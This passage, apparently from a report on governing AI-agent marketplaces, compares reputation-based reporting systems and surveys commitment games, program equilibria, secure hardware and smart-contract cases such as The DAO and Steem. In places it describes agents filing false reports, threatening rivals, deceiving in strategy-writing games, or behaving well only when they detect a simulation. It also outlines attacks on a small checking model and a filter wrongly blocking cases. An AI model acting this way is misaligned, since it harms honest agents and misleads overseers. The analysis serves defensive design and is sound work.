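where k sets how heavily false reports count. Ye and Steinhardt mostly used k = 3. A new agent starts at 2/3, or 0.67, so its first report is enough to trigger a check. One rejected report adds 3 to the bottom of the fraction and cuts its reputation to 2/6, or 0.33. A second adds 6 more and leaves it at 2/12, or 0.17. The agent can still report others, but it now needs further reports to trigger a check.

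The increasing penalty stops agents from hiding false reports among true ones. Under RepVote, the denominator is 3 + v + f, and two upheld reports make up for each rejected one. An agent that files 300 reports can therefore make 100 of them false and still have a reputation of 0.67. Under EscRepVote, the agent needs 6 upheld reports to make up for one rejection, 18 for two and 36 for three. To keep that reputation, it can make only 9 of its 300 reports false.

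The researchers scored each system by how many violators it removed compared with random removal that lost the same share of compliant agents. A score of 1 is no better than chance, and a score of 2 is about twice as good. The table gives the results for agents trained on bad data and for agents explicitly told to abuse reports.

| | Bad training: marketing | Bad training: chatbots | Bad training: fishing | Told to abuse: marketing | Told to abuse: chatbots | Told to abuse: fishing |
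|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent, and its lowest score was 1.77. Backfire won easily when bad agents constantly filed false reports, because it removed them for lying. But against badly trained chatbots, Backfire had the worst score of all, 0.72, and removing agents at random would have worked better.

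Backfire does badly when honest reporters make mistakes, or when the small model wrongly rejects a true report, because a single rejected report removes the reporter. In the marketing environment with agents told only to win, it caught as many violators as EscRepVote but wrongly removed about twice as many compliant agents. It would probably do more harm outside the experiment. The good agents in the experiment reported violations because their instructions told them to. An owner whose agent could lose its whole business over one rejected report, and gains almost nothing from an accurate one, would tell it never to report. Under EscRepVote, a mistaken reporter loses only influence, so honest agents risk much less. The law merchant goes further and pays victims whose complaints succeed.

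Some of the reports the researchers counted as false may have been true. They used GPT-5 mini to decide who had broken the rules, and it missed between a fifth and a quarter of the violators that a stronger model caught. This affects all five systems, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the exact scores.

### What the reputation formula leaves open

EscRepVote still relies on a central program. The agents only supply reports, while the small model decides who is guilty and the platform removes those found guilty. Ye and Steinhardt chose a model with just 0.6 billion parameters so that checking would take little compute, and they did not test attacks aimed at it. A violator could write posts that the model misclassifies as harmless, or a false reporter could word an accusation to mislead it. The platform could instead publish its rulings and leave the punishment to the other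 agents, like the public body in Hadfield and Weingast's model.

New names also weaken the formula. A reporter whose reputation has fallen to 0.17 can register again and return to 0.67. An attacker with many new names can have the same honest agent checked repeatedly. If each check has an independent 5% chance of wrongly finding a violation, the agent has a 64% chance of removal after 20 checks. Starting newcomers at a lower reputation would make this harder, but it would also give less weight to genuine complaints from new buyers, who may be the easiest to cheat. It is better to keep one reporting record for each owner, accept complaints only from agents with a completed order, and refuse to check the same conduct twice without new evidence.

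Even verified owners can work together. Ye and Steinhardt's mathematical analysis considers one reporter at a time and does not cover coordinated attacks. In their simulations, badly trained agents occasionally asked others to report a rival, or threatened to report a competitor themselves, but the researchers did not test a group of bad agents that planned its reports together. Such a group could make more false reports by dividing them among its members, because the penalty grows separately for each member. One agent that files 3,000 reports can make only 30 of them false and still have a reputation of 0.67, but ten agents that file 300 each can make 90 false between them.

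## Holding the platform's operator to the rules

In every system that Ye and Steinhardt tested, the platform removed the agents it found guilty. An operator with that power can also remove an honest seller that competes with one of the operator's own products. It can raise its fees once sellers have built ratings they can't take elsewhere, or invent a breach and keep a seller's bond. *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo and Weingast, 1997) describes two dilemmas that face any federation. Its members may shirk their duties to one another, and the central government may grow strong enough to overwhelm them. Better records, bonds and bans reduce shirking among agents, but they also give the operator more power that it could abuse.

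### A ruler and two groups

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, uses a game between a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B, to explain why a ruler would respect limits that no higher authority can enforce. The ruler moves first, and can respect both groups' rights, take from one group or take from both. Each group then challenges the ruler or acquiesces, without knowing what the other will do. A challenge succeeds only if both groups join it, because the ruler can stay in power with the support of one.

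*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) describes a laboratory version of the game, which is the source of the payoffs below. When the ruler takes from a group, that group loses 6, of which the ruler gains 3 and the rest is wasted. If the ruler takes from only one group, it gives 1 of its 3 to the other. A group that challenges the ruler loses 1, whether or not the challenge succeeds.

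| Outcome | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler respects both | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Ruler takes from A and shares with B | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Ruler takes from B and shares with A | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| Ruler takes from both | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Both groups challenge | 0 | 7 | 7 |

A group that challenges alone changes nothing and ends with 1 less than the table shows.

Suppose the ruler takes from both groups. If each expects the other to challenge, both do, and each gets 7 credits instead of 2. If each expects the other to acquiesce, both acquiesce, because a group that challenged alone would lose another credit.

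A ruler that fears joint resistance can take from A alone and give B a share. B then gets 9 if it acquiesces and at most 7 if it challenges, so it acquiesces whatever A does. A can't win alone, so it acquiesces too. Played once, the game has an equilibrium in which the ruler takes from both groups, and two more in which it takes from one with the other's consent. Respecting both groups produces the largest total payoff, 22, but it is not an equilibrium, because the ruler can raise its own payoff from 6 to 8 by dividing them.

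### Why B might defend A

Repetition gives B a reason to help. Suppose both groups challenge any taking, whichever of them suffers it. If either ever stands aside, they stop defending each other, and the ruler takes from both from then on. By helping A, B gives up 2 today, because it gets 7 instead of 9. In every later round it keeps 8 instead of falling to 2. B therefore helps if

6δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2

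which holds when δ is at least 0.25. At δ = 0.9, the later rounds are worth 54 today, far more than any bribe the ruler could pay out of the 3 credits it takes from A.

But B helps only if it believes that the ruler will target it next. If B expects to keep receiving its share, it never challenges the ruler and earns 9 in every round. That is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are.

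The groups therefore have to agree in advance which acts they will both treat as an attack on both. Weingast's solution is an agreed public limit on the ruler, such as a constitution or a pact between elites. The limit gives the groups a common classification of the ruler's acts, like the one in the buyers' boycott, so each group knows when the other will resist.

Suppose an operator has promised "reasonable fees" and then raises its fee for small sellers from 5% to 8% while giving large sellers a discount. Small sellers would say the operator broke its promise, while large sellers would call it a price change. If the operator had instead promised that no seller would ever pay more than 5%, large sellers would still like their discount, but they would know the operator had broken a promise that also protected them.

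### People playing the ruler's game

Cason and Mui ran the game with students, in groups of one leader and two responders. Some groups changed members after every round, while others stayed together for longer. In half of the main conditions, the responders could privately tell each other whether they intended to challenge, but they didn't have to follow through. The table gives the share of later rounds in which the leader took from at least one responder.

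| How long each group stayed together | No messages | Private messages |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 92.5% | 75.3% |
| Eight rounds on average, with an uncertain end | 87.9% | 53.2% |
| Eight rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% |
| Fifty rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% |

Leaders soon learned to divide the responders. In the first ten rounds, the two responders jointly defeated 69% of attempts to take from both. After that, more than 95% of takings were from only one responder.

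Repetition on its own helped less than we would expect from Weingast's argument, because leaders can also remember and punish. Among the eight-round games where leaders kept taking, there were nine in which only the favoured responder had resisted in the first round. In eight of those nine, the leader made that responder the next victim. The researchers then shuffled the responders' labels every round so that the leader couldn't tell who had resisted. The rate at which favoured responders challenged rose from 12.8% to 30.2%, and joint resistance rose from 8.4% to 24.8%.

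Messages worked mainly when the favoured responder promised to resist. The two responders almost never resisted together without that promise, but did so 48% to 70% of the time when both promised. Cason and Mui (2015) found much the same results in *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* when a group of people made each player's decisions, which is useful because many owners of agents are companies.

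Even in the best condition, leaders broke the limit in 44% of rounds. Cason and Mui attribute part of the resistance to some people's willingness to give up money to stop a leader they disapprove of. Language models have so far shown little of that willingness, so a platform's agents might resist less than the students did unless their owners tell them to.

### How an operator differs from a king

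On a platform, the operator is the ruler and the agents' owners are the groups, perhaps large sellers and small ones. Owners challenge the operator by withdrawing their agents. If enough agents leave, the operator loses its fees and soon its market.

Owners have some advantages over citizens. An owner can escape the operator by leaving the platform, even if no one else leaves, while a citizen who rebels alone only suffers for it. Courts and regulators also have authority over an operator, which no one had over a king, though lawsuits are slow and the operator may be in another country.

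In other ways the operator is stronger. It can fill the market with its own agents, so that it no longer needs the owners who object. It also usually carries the agents' messages, and its software can read all of them, whereas a king's spies could not read every letter. The operator can therefore find out who is planning to leave and punish them before they do. Cason and Mui point out that leaders have good reason to make their subordinates' conversations observable, and mention disputes over employers monitoring staff email about unions.

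The calculation for B also assumes that the operator wants to stay in business. An operator close to bankruptcy may gain more by seizing the bonds it holds than it could earn from fees, and the threat of a boycott next month won't deter it.

### England after 1688

A ruler may want to give up some power because nobody will lend to a borrower who can break the contract at will. Political economists call the solution a credible commitment, a promise others believe because the promiser either can't break it or would lose more than it gained by breaking it.

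The best-known example comes from *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989). Seventeenth-century English kings forced subjects to lend them money and changed the terms afterwards. In 1672 Charles II suspended most of the Crown's repayments. Lenders were wary, so the Crown could borrow little, and only at high interest rates.

In the Glorious Revolution of 1688–89, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. From then on, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or alter the terms of loans. Parliament had shown it could remove a king who broke this bargain, and it gave a king who kept the bargain a reliable income. According to this account, these limits on the Crown's power allowed it to borrow more. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s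 to 3% in the 1730s.

Historians have challenged almost every part of this account. *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth* (Clark, 1996) found no change around 1688 in the returns on land and other private assets, which suggests that private property was already fairly safe. *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (Sussman and Yafeh, 2006) found that the government's borrowing rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars. *Partisan Politics and Public Debt* (Stasavage, 2007) links cheaper borrowing to periods when the Whigs, the party closer to the government's creditors, controlled Parliament, so Parliament's veto may have protected lenders mainly when their political allies held it.

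Cox (2012) replies in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* that the evidence does show a sharp break, but North and Weingast emphasised the wrong reforms. Cox gives more weight to ministerial responsibility, under which Parliament could punish the ministers who carried out the king's policies. Removing a minister was much easier than removing a king, which took a revolution. Pincus and Robinson (2011), in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, also think that 1688 mattered, but attribute the change more to a shift in political power than to new formal rules.

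The dispute weakens the English case as evidence that a charter creates trust by itself. An operator that publishes one should not expect owners to deposit more money immediately. Making named executives personally liable for breaches may also work better than threatening to ruin the whole company, because owners will hesitate to destroy a market they depend on.

### Merchants who left together

Medieval cities had a similar problem with foreign traders. A city profited from their business, but once they had arrived with their goods, its ruler could rob them or fail to protect them. Merchants could threaten not to return, but *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) shows that this threat was too weak if each merchant made it alone, because losing one merchant barely reduced the ruler's income in a busy city.

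The same is true of a large platform. Suppose 500 owners each pay an operator 1 credit per period in fees, and the operator can seize 20 credits from any one of them. If only the victim leaves, the operator loses future fees worth 9 credits at δ = 0.9, or less if a newcomer takes the victim's place, so it still profits from the seizure. If 100 owners leave together, it loses 900 credits, far more than it seized.

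A boycott also tempts merchants to break it. Goods run short in the boycotted city, so anyone who still trades there can charge more, and the ruler can offer them special terms. Greif and colleagues therefore argue that merchants needed a guild with power over its own members as well as a way to spread news. In 1358 the German Hansa, a league of trading towns, boycotted Bruges and threatened to permanently expel any member that traded there. Bruges tried to get around the boycott by offering privileges to several towns. Cologne, a Hansa member, refused the offer, and Bruges came to terms in 1360.

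Hadfield and Weingast treat these coalitions as a way to obtain protection from rulers who were not constrained by law. But Ogilvie (2011), in *Institutions and European Trade*, argues that merchant guilds were mostly cartels that bought privileges from rulers, shut out competitors and overcharged customers. Both accounts could be right, since a guild that can cut off a city's trade can also fix prices. An association of agent owners would have the same power, so a designer should open it to every owner and allow boycotts only when the operator breaches its published limits.

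### A council that hears about broken promises

Supporters can hold a leader to a promise only if they learn when the leader has cheated one of them. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, models a leader who needs captains to fight off challengers and promises them a share of the revenue afterwards. Once the leader has won, he is tempted to keep the money.

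Myerson first considers an absolute leader, who deals with each captain separately. A cheated captain can withdraw support, but the others never find out and keep fighting. The captains know this, so they doubt any promise to maintain a large force. Myerson proves that such a leader would always benefit from committing to more captains than the leader can credibly promise to keep.

A court solves the problem by bringing the captains together. If the leader cheats one, that captain complains, all the others stop trusting the leader, and nobody fights the next challenger. The leader can still keep all the revenue until that challenger arrives. It prefers to pay only if the captains' share of revenue is no more than

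λp/(r + λ)

where λ is the average number of challengers per year, p is the chance of defeating each one with the captains' help, and r is the yearly rate at which the leader discounts the future. With a challenger every five years, an even chance of winning and r = 5%, the leader can credibly promise 40% of its revenue. If a challenger appears only every twenty years, the figure falls to 25%, because the leader seldom needs help. An operator with no serious rival is in the same position, and owners should trust its promises less.

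An operator that handles every complaint in a private support ticket resembles the absolute leader. If it removes one seller out of ten thousand, the rest may never notice. Myerson observes that in a prince's court, the others could infer that something was wrong even from one courtier's unexpected absence. A platform needs an owners' council that sees every removal, fee change and withheld payment, and that can question the operator in front of all its members. The council doesn't need the power to overrule the operator, provided that its members would take their business elsewhere if the operator broke the rules.

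### Staff who drag their feet

An operator needs someone to do the work of falsifying thousands of ratings. *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (Dragu and Polborn, 2013) uses this dependence to explain how law can restrain a ruler. In its model, the ruler chooses a legal or an illegal policy, and officials then decide how much effort to put into it. If the ruler later loses power, officials may be punished for illegal acts, and the punishment is heavier for those who did more. Greece prosecuted soldiers and police within two years of its dictatorship's fall in 1974. In Chile and Argentina, courts began convicting hundreds of officials more than twenty years after military rule.

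Suppose that falsifying ratings would be worth 10 to an operator if its staff put in full effort, while running the ratings honestly is worth 7. If fear of prosecution makes the staff put in only half the effort, falsification is worth 5, and the operator does better to stay honest.

Each official's best choice depends on what the others do. If everyone works hard for the ruler, the ruler will probably survive and nobody will be punished for the crime, so working hard looks safe. If most hold back, the ruler will probably fall, and anyone who worked hard is in danger. Both patterns can be equilibria. Dragu and Polborn suggest that a widely known law can tip officials towards holding back, because each expects the others to regard the order as illegal. A secret code of conduct would not have this effect.

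This check weakens as operators replace staff with AI agents. An AI instance that exists only for one task can't lose a career or be prosecuted. It may still refuse an order to break the rules because its developer trained it to, but the operator can switch to a model that complies. It therefore makes sense to require two named people to approve any change to ratings, bans or bonds, and to protect them if they refuse.

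### Keeping the stakes low

*Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast, 2012) estimates the half-life of democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 at sixteen years. Research on the constitutions that survived describes several conditions that a platform could copy.

Hardin (1989), in *Why a Constitution?*, and Ordeshook (1992), in *Constitutional Stability*, see a constitution more as a means of coordination than as a contract. People keep to it because everyone else does and because agreeing on a replacement would be hard. This helps a good constitution survive temporary discontent, but it also keeps people following a mediocre one.

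Coordination needs an event that everyone can see. Citizens who each observe a different part of a government's record will struggle to agree on when to protest. Fearon (2011), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, argues that regular elections help because a ruler who cancels or blatantly rigs one gives the whole country the same signal at the same time. An operator could create such a signal by publishing an independent audit of its bond fund on the first of every month. Even owners who can't interpret the accounts would notice a missing audit.

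Most importantly, the losing side must be able to tolerate its loss. Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions* summarises three conditions for a stable constitution from work by Mittal and Weingast. A constitution should limit what governments may do, so that the losers of an election keep what they value most. It should set those limits clearly enough that citizens agree on when a government has crossed them. And it should adapt to shocks such as new technology while still meeting the first two conditions.

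On a platform, the first condition means limiting how much a seller can lose in a single dispute. Suppose a seller's future business there is worth 18 credits. It can accept an unfair ruling and carry on if the most it can lose is 2. If it could lose all 18, it may leave at the first sign of trouble or bribe whoever decides the dispute. An operator can lower the stakes by paying sellers weekly instead of quarterly and by capping the penalty it can impose before an appeal.

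Mittal and Weingast (2013) judge in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* that democracy in the United States was self-enforcing by about 1800, except over slavery. Weingast's *American Civil War Project* describes how a "balance rule" gave the Southern states a veto over national policy. As long as the veto held, attacks on slavery could not succeed, and most Northern politicians avoided them. The country had to decide three times how to extend the balance to new territories. Compromises in 1820 and 1850 preserved it, but the attempt in 1861 failed and war followed. The rule kept the stakes low for slaveholders by leaving millions of people enslaved, so stability is a poor measure of whether a constitution is good.

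The balance of power can also shift without any change to the constitution. Gowder (2016), in *The Logic of Commitment*, argues that law survives only if it serves the people needed to enforce it. Nobles who can restrain a king because they command the soldiers lose that protection once he builds his own army. A ruler who finds a new source of money can bribe part of the opposition. On a platform, the warning signs would be that the operator's own agents supply a growing share of the market, or that the operator earns most of its income elsewhere. Owners should seek stronger protections while the operator still needs their participation.

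### Constitutions that companies write for their AI

Several AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution. Hall (2026), in *The Enlightened Absolutists*, objects that this constitution does not bind Anthropic, which writes, interprets and enforces it and can rewrite it at any time. Hall, a political economist, compares Anthropic to Frederick the Great of Prussia, who believed in religious tolerance and abolishing torture but built nothing that bound his successors. A takeover or a change of management could likewise end Anthropic's good intentions.

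Hall acknowledges that Anthropic has thought about the danger. In its constitution, the company tells Claude to resist attempts to concentrate power illegitimately, including Anthropic's own. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that ordinary corporate governance is "unlikely to be up to the task" of governing AI companies. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which should eventually choose a majority of its board. In the constitution, Anthropic says it has internal safeguards against misusing Claude and aims to make them easier for outsiders to trust. It also explains there that it uses the word "constitution" mainly to mean what constitutes Claude's character. OpenAI calls its document a Model Spec, and Hall thinks it was probably wise to avoid the word "constitution".

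Anthropic's explanation answers the complaint about the name but not the complaint about power. Hall writes that "the constitution contains its own override." A model that refuses illegitimate orders resembles Dragu and Polborn's officials who are reluctant to carry them out, except that Anthropic can retrain the model.

Hall mainly proposes that courts, regulators or an outside body with contractual powers impose penalties that the company could not escape by dismissing the enforcer. As a first step, Hall suggests an outside board of five to seven members with access to safety evaluations and internal deliberations. The board could delay any release by 90 days, on its own vote or after a petition by employees. If the company refused to grant that power, the board could at least warn the public.

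Such a board is an outside enforcer, so a company could capture or deceive it like any other. Hall argues that constraints must be self-enforcing, and the proposals come closest to this when they give other people a reason to act. The public alarm could work like a complaint in Myerson's court if employees, customers and investors would leave when they heard it. The petition relies on the company's dependence on its staff.

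Hall also suggests that one company could promise to accept outside review once its main rivals promise the same. No company would then have to slow down alone, which removes one reason to refuse. But the companies would have to agree on what counts as a breach, and each would need a way to check that the others had kept their promises.

According to Hall, a company that binds itself to rules may win over researchers and customers, as England won over lenders. But if English interest rates took decades to settle, the reward may come too slowly for a company racing its competitors.

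### What to build into the platform

A designer can start with limits that every owner can check, such as "The operator takes at most 5% of any order, pays sellers every Friday, and removes no agent before publishing the ruling." An operator might obey these limits and still mistreat sellers by ranking them lower in the search results, so the limits should also cover ranking. The operator could publish its ranking rule and let any owner test it on past searches.

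News of a breach has to reach all the agents' owners at once, and each owner has to know that the others have received it. If the operator delivers the news, the operator can delay it or tell different owners different things. Agents could instead fetch a signed daily log from several independent servers, compare the copies, and alert their owners if the copies differ or the log is late. The operator can't quietly remove a seller if the log has to list every removal.

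Owners also need to discuss a response without exposing whoever speaks first. Cason and Mui's results support using a channel that the operator can't read. An outside body could also collect conditional pledges to leave, like those suggested earlier for boycotts, and keep the names secret until enough owners had signed. It would have to check that each pledge came from a different owner, or the operator could use its own accounts to trigger the pledges before enough real owners had signed.

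None of this helps if owners would lose too much business by leaving. An honest seller that moves to a rival platform without its record loses as much business as one that starts again under a new name. Portable records, such as the signed credentials described earlier, prevent this loss. Buyers should sign these records so that a rival platform doesn't have to trust the old operator.

The right to leave makes it harder to punish agents, because an agent barred for cheating can also move to another platform. The record an agent takes with it should therefore include any unpaid judgments against it. An operator could abuse this by inventing a judgment against a seller that is about to leave, so each judgment should come with its reasons and evidence, and the new platform should be free to reject it.

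Exit rights come too late if the operator suddenly disappears with everyone's bonds, but dividing custody reduces what it can take. A bank or trust company could hold the bonds and release them only when two of three parties agree, such as the operator, the owners' council and an independent arbitrator. A separate registry could hold identities, and owners could keep copies of the rating history. Dividing custody slows routine work, and two of the key holders could still collude. Bandeira (2024) studies the same problem in constitutions, where a leader may bribe or threaten the enforcers. The designer should choose key holders with different sources of income and check that none depends on the operator for most of its business.

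## Replacing an enforcer with code

Key holders can collude because each decides every time whether to do the job honestly. A program that releases a bond only under preset conditions makes no such decision, so bribes and threats can't change what it does. But people still have to trust those who wrote the program, those who run it and those who can change it.

Since the 1980s, game theorists have studied an extreme version of this idea, in which players let programs decide for them and each program reads the others' code before acting.

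### Programs that read each other

Suppose two strangers play a prisoner's dilemma only once. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns 1 more whatever the other player does, so both defect, and there is no next round in which to punish them.

Now suppose each player submits a program that reads the other's source code before choosing, and both submit this one: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." The copies cooperate and each player gets 3. A player that submits anything else faces a program that defects, and gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching alone, so cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single round. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, credits the idea to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.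 Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, extended it to games with any number of players.

The trick is fragile. An extra comment in one program is enough to make both defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that both also defect if one player writes in C++ and the other in Python. Programs written independently by strangers would almost never match.

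In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) replaced the comparison with a proof. Their program cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. Let the statement be "both programs cooperate". If it were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this conditional from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement itself. Both programs therefore find the proof and cooperate.

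Another repair, described in *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018), is a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. Without the chance of cooperating outright, two such programs would simulate each other forever. With a 5% chance, the chain of simulations ends after 20 runs on average. An opponent that always defects then gets 4 in 5% of games and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.15, so it would do better to cooperate and get 3.

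With three players, each simulation can start two more, so the number of simulations can double with each level. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which they use to stop at the same depth. Someone then has to supply random numbers that no player can manipulate.

These repairs are mostly compatible. Oesterheld showed that three proof-based programs and the simulating one all cooperate with one another if their settings are reasonable, so players don't have to agree in advance on which of the four to use. The program that looks for an exact copy of itself cooperates with none of them.

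### When the players are language models

An agent built on a language model is much harder to inspect. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Another party could simulate the agent without understanding the model, but would need a working copy of the agent, including its instructions and memory, which most owners would refuse to hand over. An agent that could recognise a simulation might also cooperate there and defect in the real interaction. Even after an honest inspection, the owner could change the instructions or replace the model.

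One way around this is to have language models write short programs that play for them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models understand such programs. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

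They then had agents running on Kimi K2 write programs to play each other. Before each rewrite, an agent could read its opponent's last program. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. They then used the scores to simulate a population in which successful types spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the agents that only maximised their score always took over. So readable code made cooperation possible but did not guarantee it. The best models of December 2026 are far stronger and would probably read code better, but they would also be better at hiding a trap in it.

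In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), players wrote their strategies in ordinary language instead of code, and a language model decided what each strategy would do on reading another. In each game, one player held 60 units and could either split them evenly or keep everything. Mirror, a strategy that shares with anyone who would share with it, placed first of nine. Always sharing came eighth and always taking came last.

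When Mirror meets a copy of itself, sharing and taking are both consistent with its text. Claude Opus 4.6, which judged the games, chose sharing. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with it in 79 of the 81 cases and Claude Fable 5 in 78, although Fable 5's safety filters wrongly blocked eight cases, which an older Claude model judged instead. Players in such a game trust both the judge and the company that sets its filters and decides when to update it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) similarly treats language models as approximate interpreters of each other's programs. An approximate interpreter may not be good enough against a cheat that can rewrite its strategy until the interpreter misreads it.

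### Proving which model is running

Secure hardware partly solves the problem of an owner who swaps models after an inspection. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, designed so that even the computer's owner can't see into it or alter what runs there. The chip can sign a statement identifying the program inside. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, explain that a user can check a model's digital fingerprint this way before sending it any data. On Nvidia's Hopper chips, the protection slows models by no more than about 7%. A buyer could check the seller's model and instructions again before every order.

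The same secure hardware can make an agent forget, which allows deals that are difficult for people because they can't credibly promise to forget what they have seen. For example, a buyer may want to inspect a dataset before paying, but may no longer need to buy it after seeing it. The buyer's agent can inspect the data inside the hardware's sealed area, which deletes everything the agent learned unless the buyer pays.

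A fingerprint identifies a model without showing how it will behave, so it is most useful for a model that others have already tested. Nothing prevents the owner from running a second, unrestricted agent on another machine. The seal can also fail, and Schlegel and Sun list attacks that extract secrets by measuring a chip's timing or its pattern of memory use. Every user also has to trust the manufacturer, because a signed statement is worthless if the manufacturer's keys leak or a government forces the manufacturer to sign a false statement.

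### Contracts that carry themselves out

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that carries out agreed terms automatically when set conditions are met. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy and update by shared rules, so no single company can secretly alter it.

A smart contract can solve the prisoner's dilemma without either player reading the other's code. Suppose each player deposits 2 units, and a player that defects alone forfeits its deposit to the other. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector earns 0 + 2 = 2, more than the 1 from defecting too. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

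Tewolde and colleagues compared how well contracts, repetition, reputation and mediators get language models to cooperate. A mediator is a third party that chooses moves for the players who delegate to it, based on who else has delegated. Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation among capable models, while cooperation based on repeated play fell sharply when partners kept changing. However, the payments in these contracts depended on moves in a simple game, which a program can observe perfectly.

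In the data-cleaning market, a contract could hold the buyer's 10 credits, run the checks attached to the order, and pay the seller if no more than 1% of rows fail. This prevents the buyer from refusing to pay for work that passes, and the seller from taking the money without delivering. But the contract can't stop the seller from secretly copying the buyer's data and selling it elsewhere. If someone proves this happened, the contract can take only what the seller deposited. It also can't enforce a duty to "act in the buyer's interest" unless somebody turns those words into a test or the contract passes the question to a judge.

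Another difficulty is that a contract can't observe facts outside the blockchain. If payment depends on whether a parcel arrived, someone has to report the arrival, and the contract will execute the same way whether the report is true or false. A reporter that would lose future fees worth 18 credits by lying still has reason to lie for a bribe of 19, so it shouldn't have sole control over a contract worth more than 18. If five such reporters vote and the majority decides, a briber needs three of them and has to pay more than 54 credits in total.

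### Two times that users overruled the code

A contract also carries out its author's mistakes. In spring 2016, investors put about $150 million worth of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, into The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract. The fund's terms gave the code priority over any description of it in words. The contract mistakenly paid out withdrawals before updating the balance, so a program could request the same money repeatedly. On 17 June, an attacker used this error to drain about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. Under the contract's own rules, nobody could spend that money for about four weeks, which gave everyone else time to debate what to do.

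Some users said the attacker had only done what the code allowed, and others called it theft. In an informal vote, holders of about 87% of the participating ether favoured returning the money, though only around 5% of all ether was represented. On 20 July 2016, most of the network switched to new software that moved the money into a contract from which investors could withdraw it. A minority kept running the old software. Their version, in which the theft was never reversed, survives as Ethereum Classic.

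The people who chose which software to run were therefore the contract's enforcer. They seldom intervene. In November 2017, a user accidentally froze about 514,000 ether, worth roughly $150 million. The owners asked for a similar rescue but never got one.

The other case is Steem, a blockchain that ran a social network. Its users voted for "witnesses", the people who ran its computers, with votes in proportion to their tokens, and the top twenty witnesses controlled the software. A company called Steemit held about a fifth of all tokens and had told users that it would not use those tokens to vote. On 14 February 2020, Steemit announced a deal with Justin Sun, the founder of the Tron blockchain, who was taking over the company. The witnesses feared that Sun would use Steemit's tokens to seize control, so on 23 February they changed the software to freeze them.

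On 2 March, three exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, backed Sun by voting with their customers' tokens. Within hours, these votes had replaced all twenty top witnesses, and the new witnesses lifted the freeze. A public breach like this helps people resist together. After protests, Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes. Users voted some of their own witnesses back in, but neither side had enough witnesses to change the software. On 20 March, many users left together for Hive, a copy of the blockchain that kept users' posts and balances but left out Steemit's tokens.

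The users could leave with their records without asking anyone because the ledger was public. Owners on an ordinary platform would need the portable records described earlier to do the same. But the users did more than defend a rule, because their witnesses froze tokens Sun had paid for, and did so before he misused them. Steem's new witnesses retaliated on 20 May by taking 23.6 million tokens, worth about $5 million, from 64 accounts, many of which belonged to opponents. Somebody then diverted the tokens to an exchange and asked it to return them to their owners.

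In both cases, the code's rules stayed in force only as long as enough people kept running it. A designer who relies on a smart contract should therefore find out who can change the underlying software, how many of them have to agree, and how much warning users would get. Steem also shows the danger of leaving voting tokens with a custodian. The exchanges voted with other people's tokens, and the software could not detect this because it only counted tokens.

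### Two designs for AI agents

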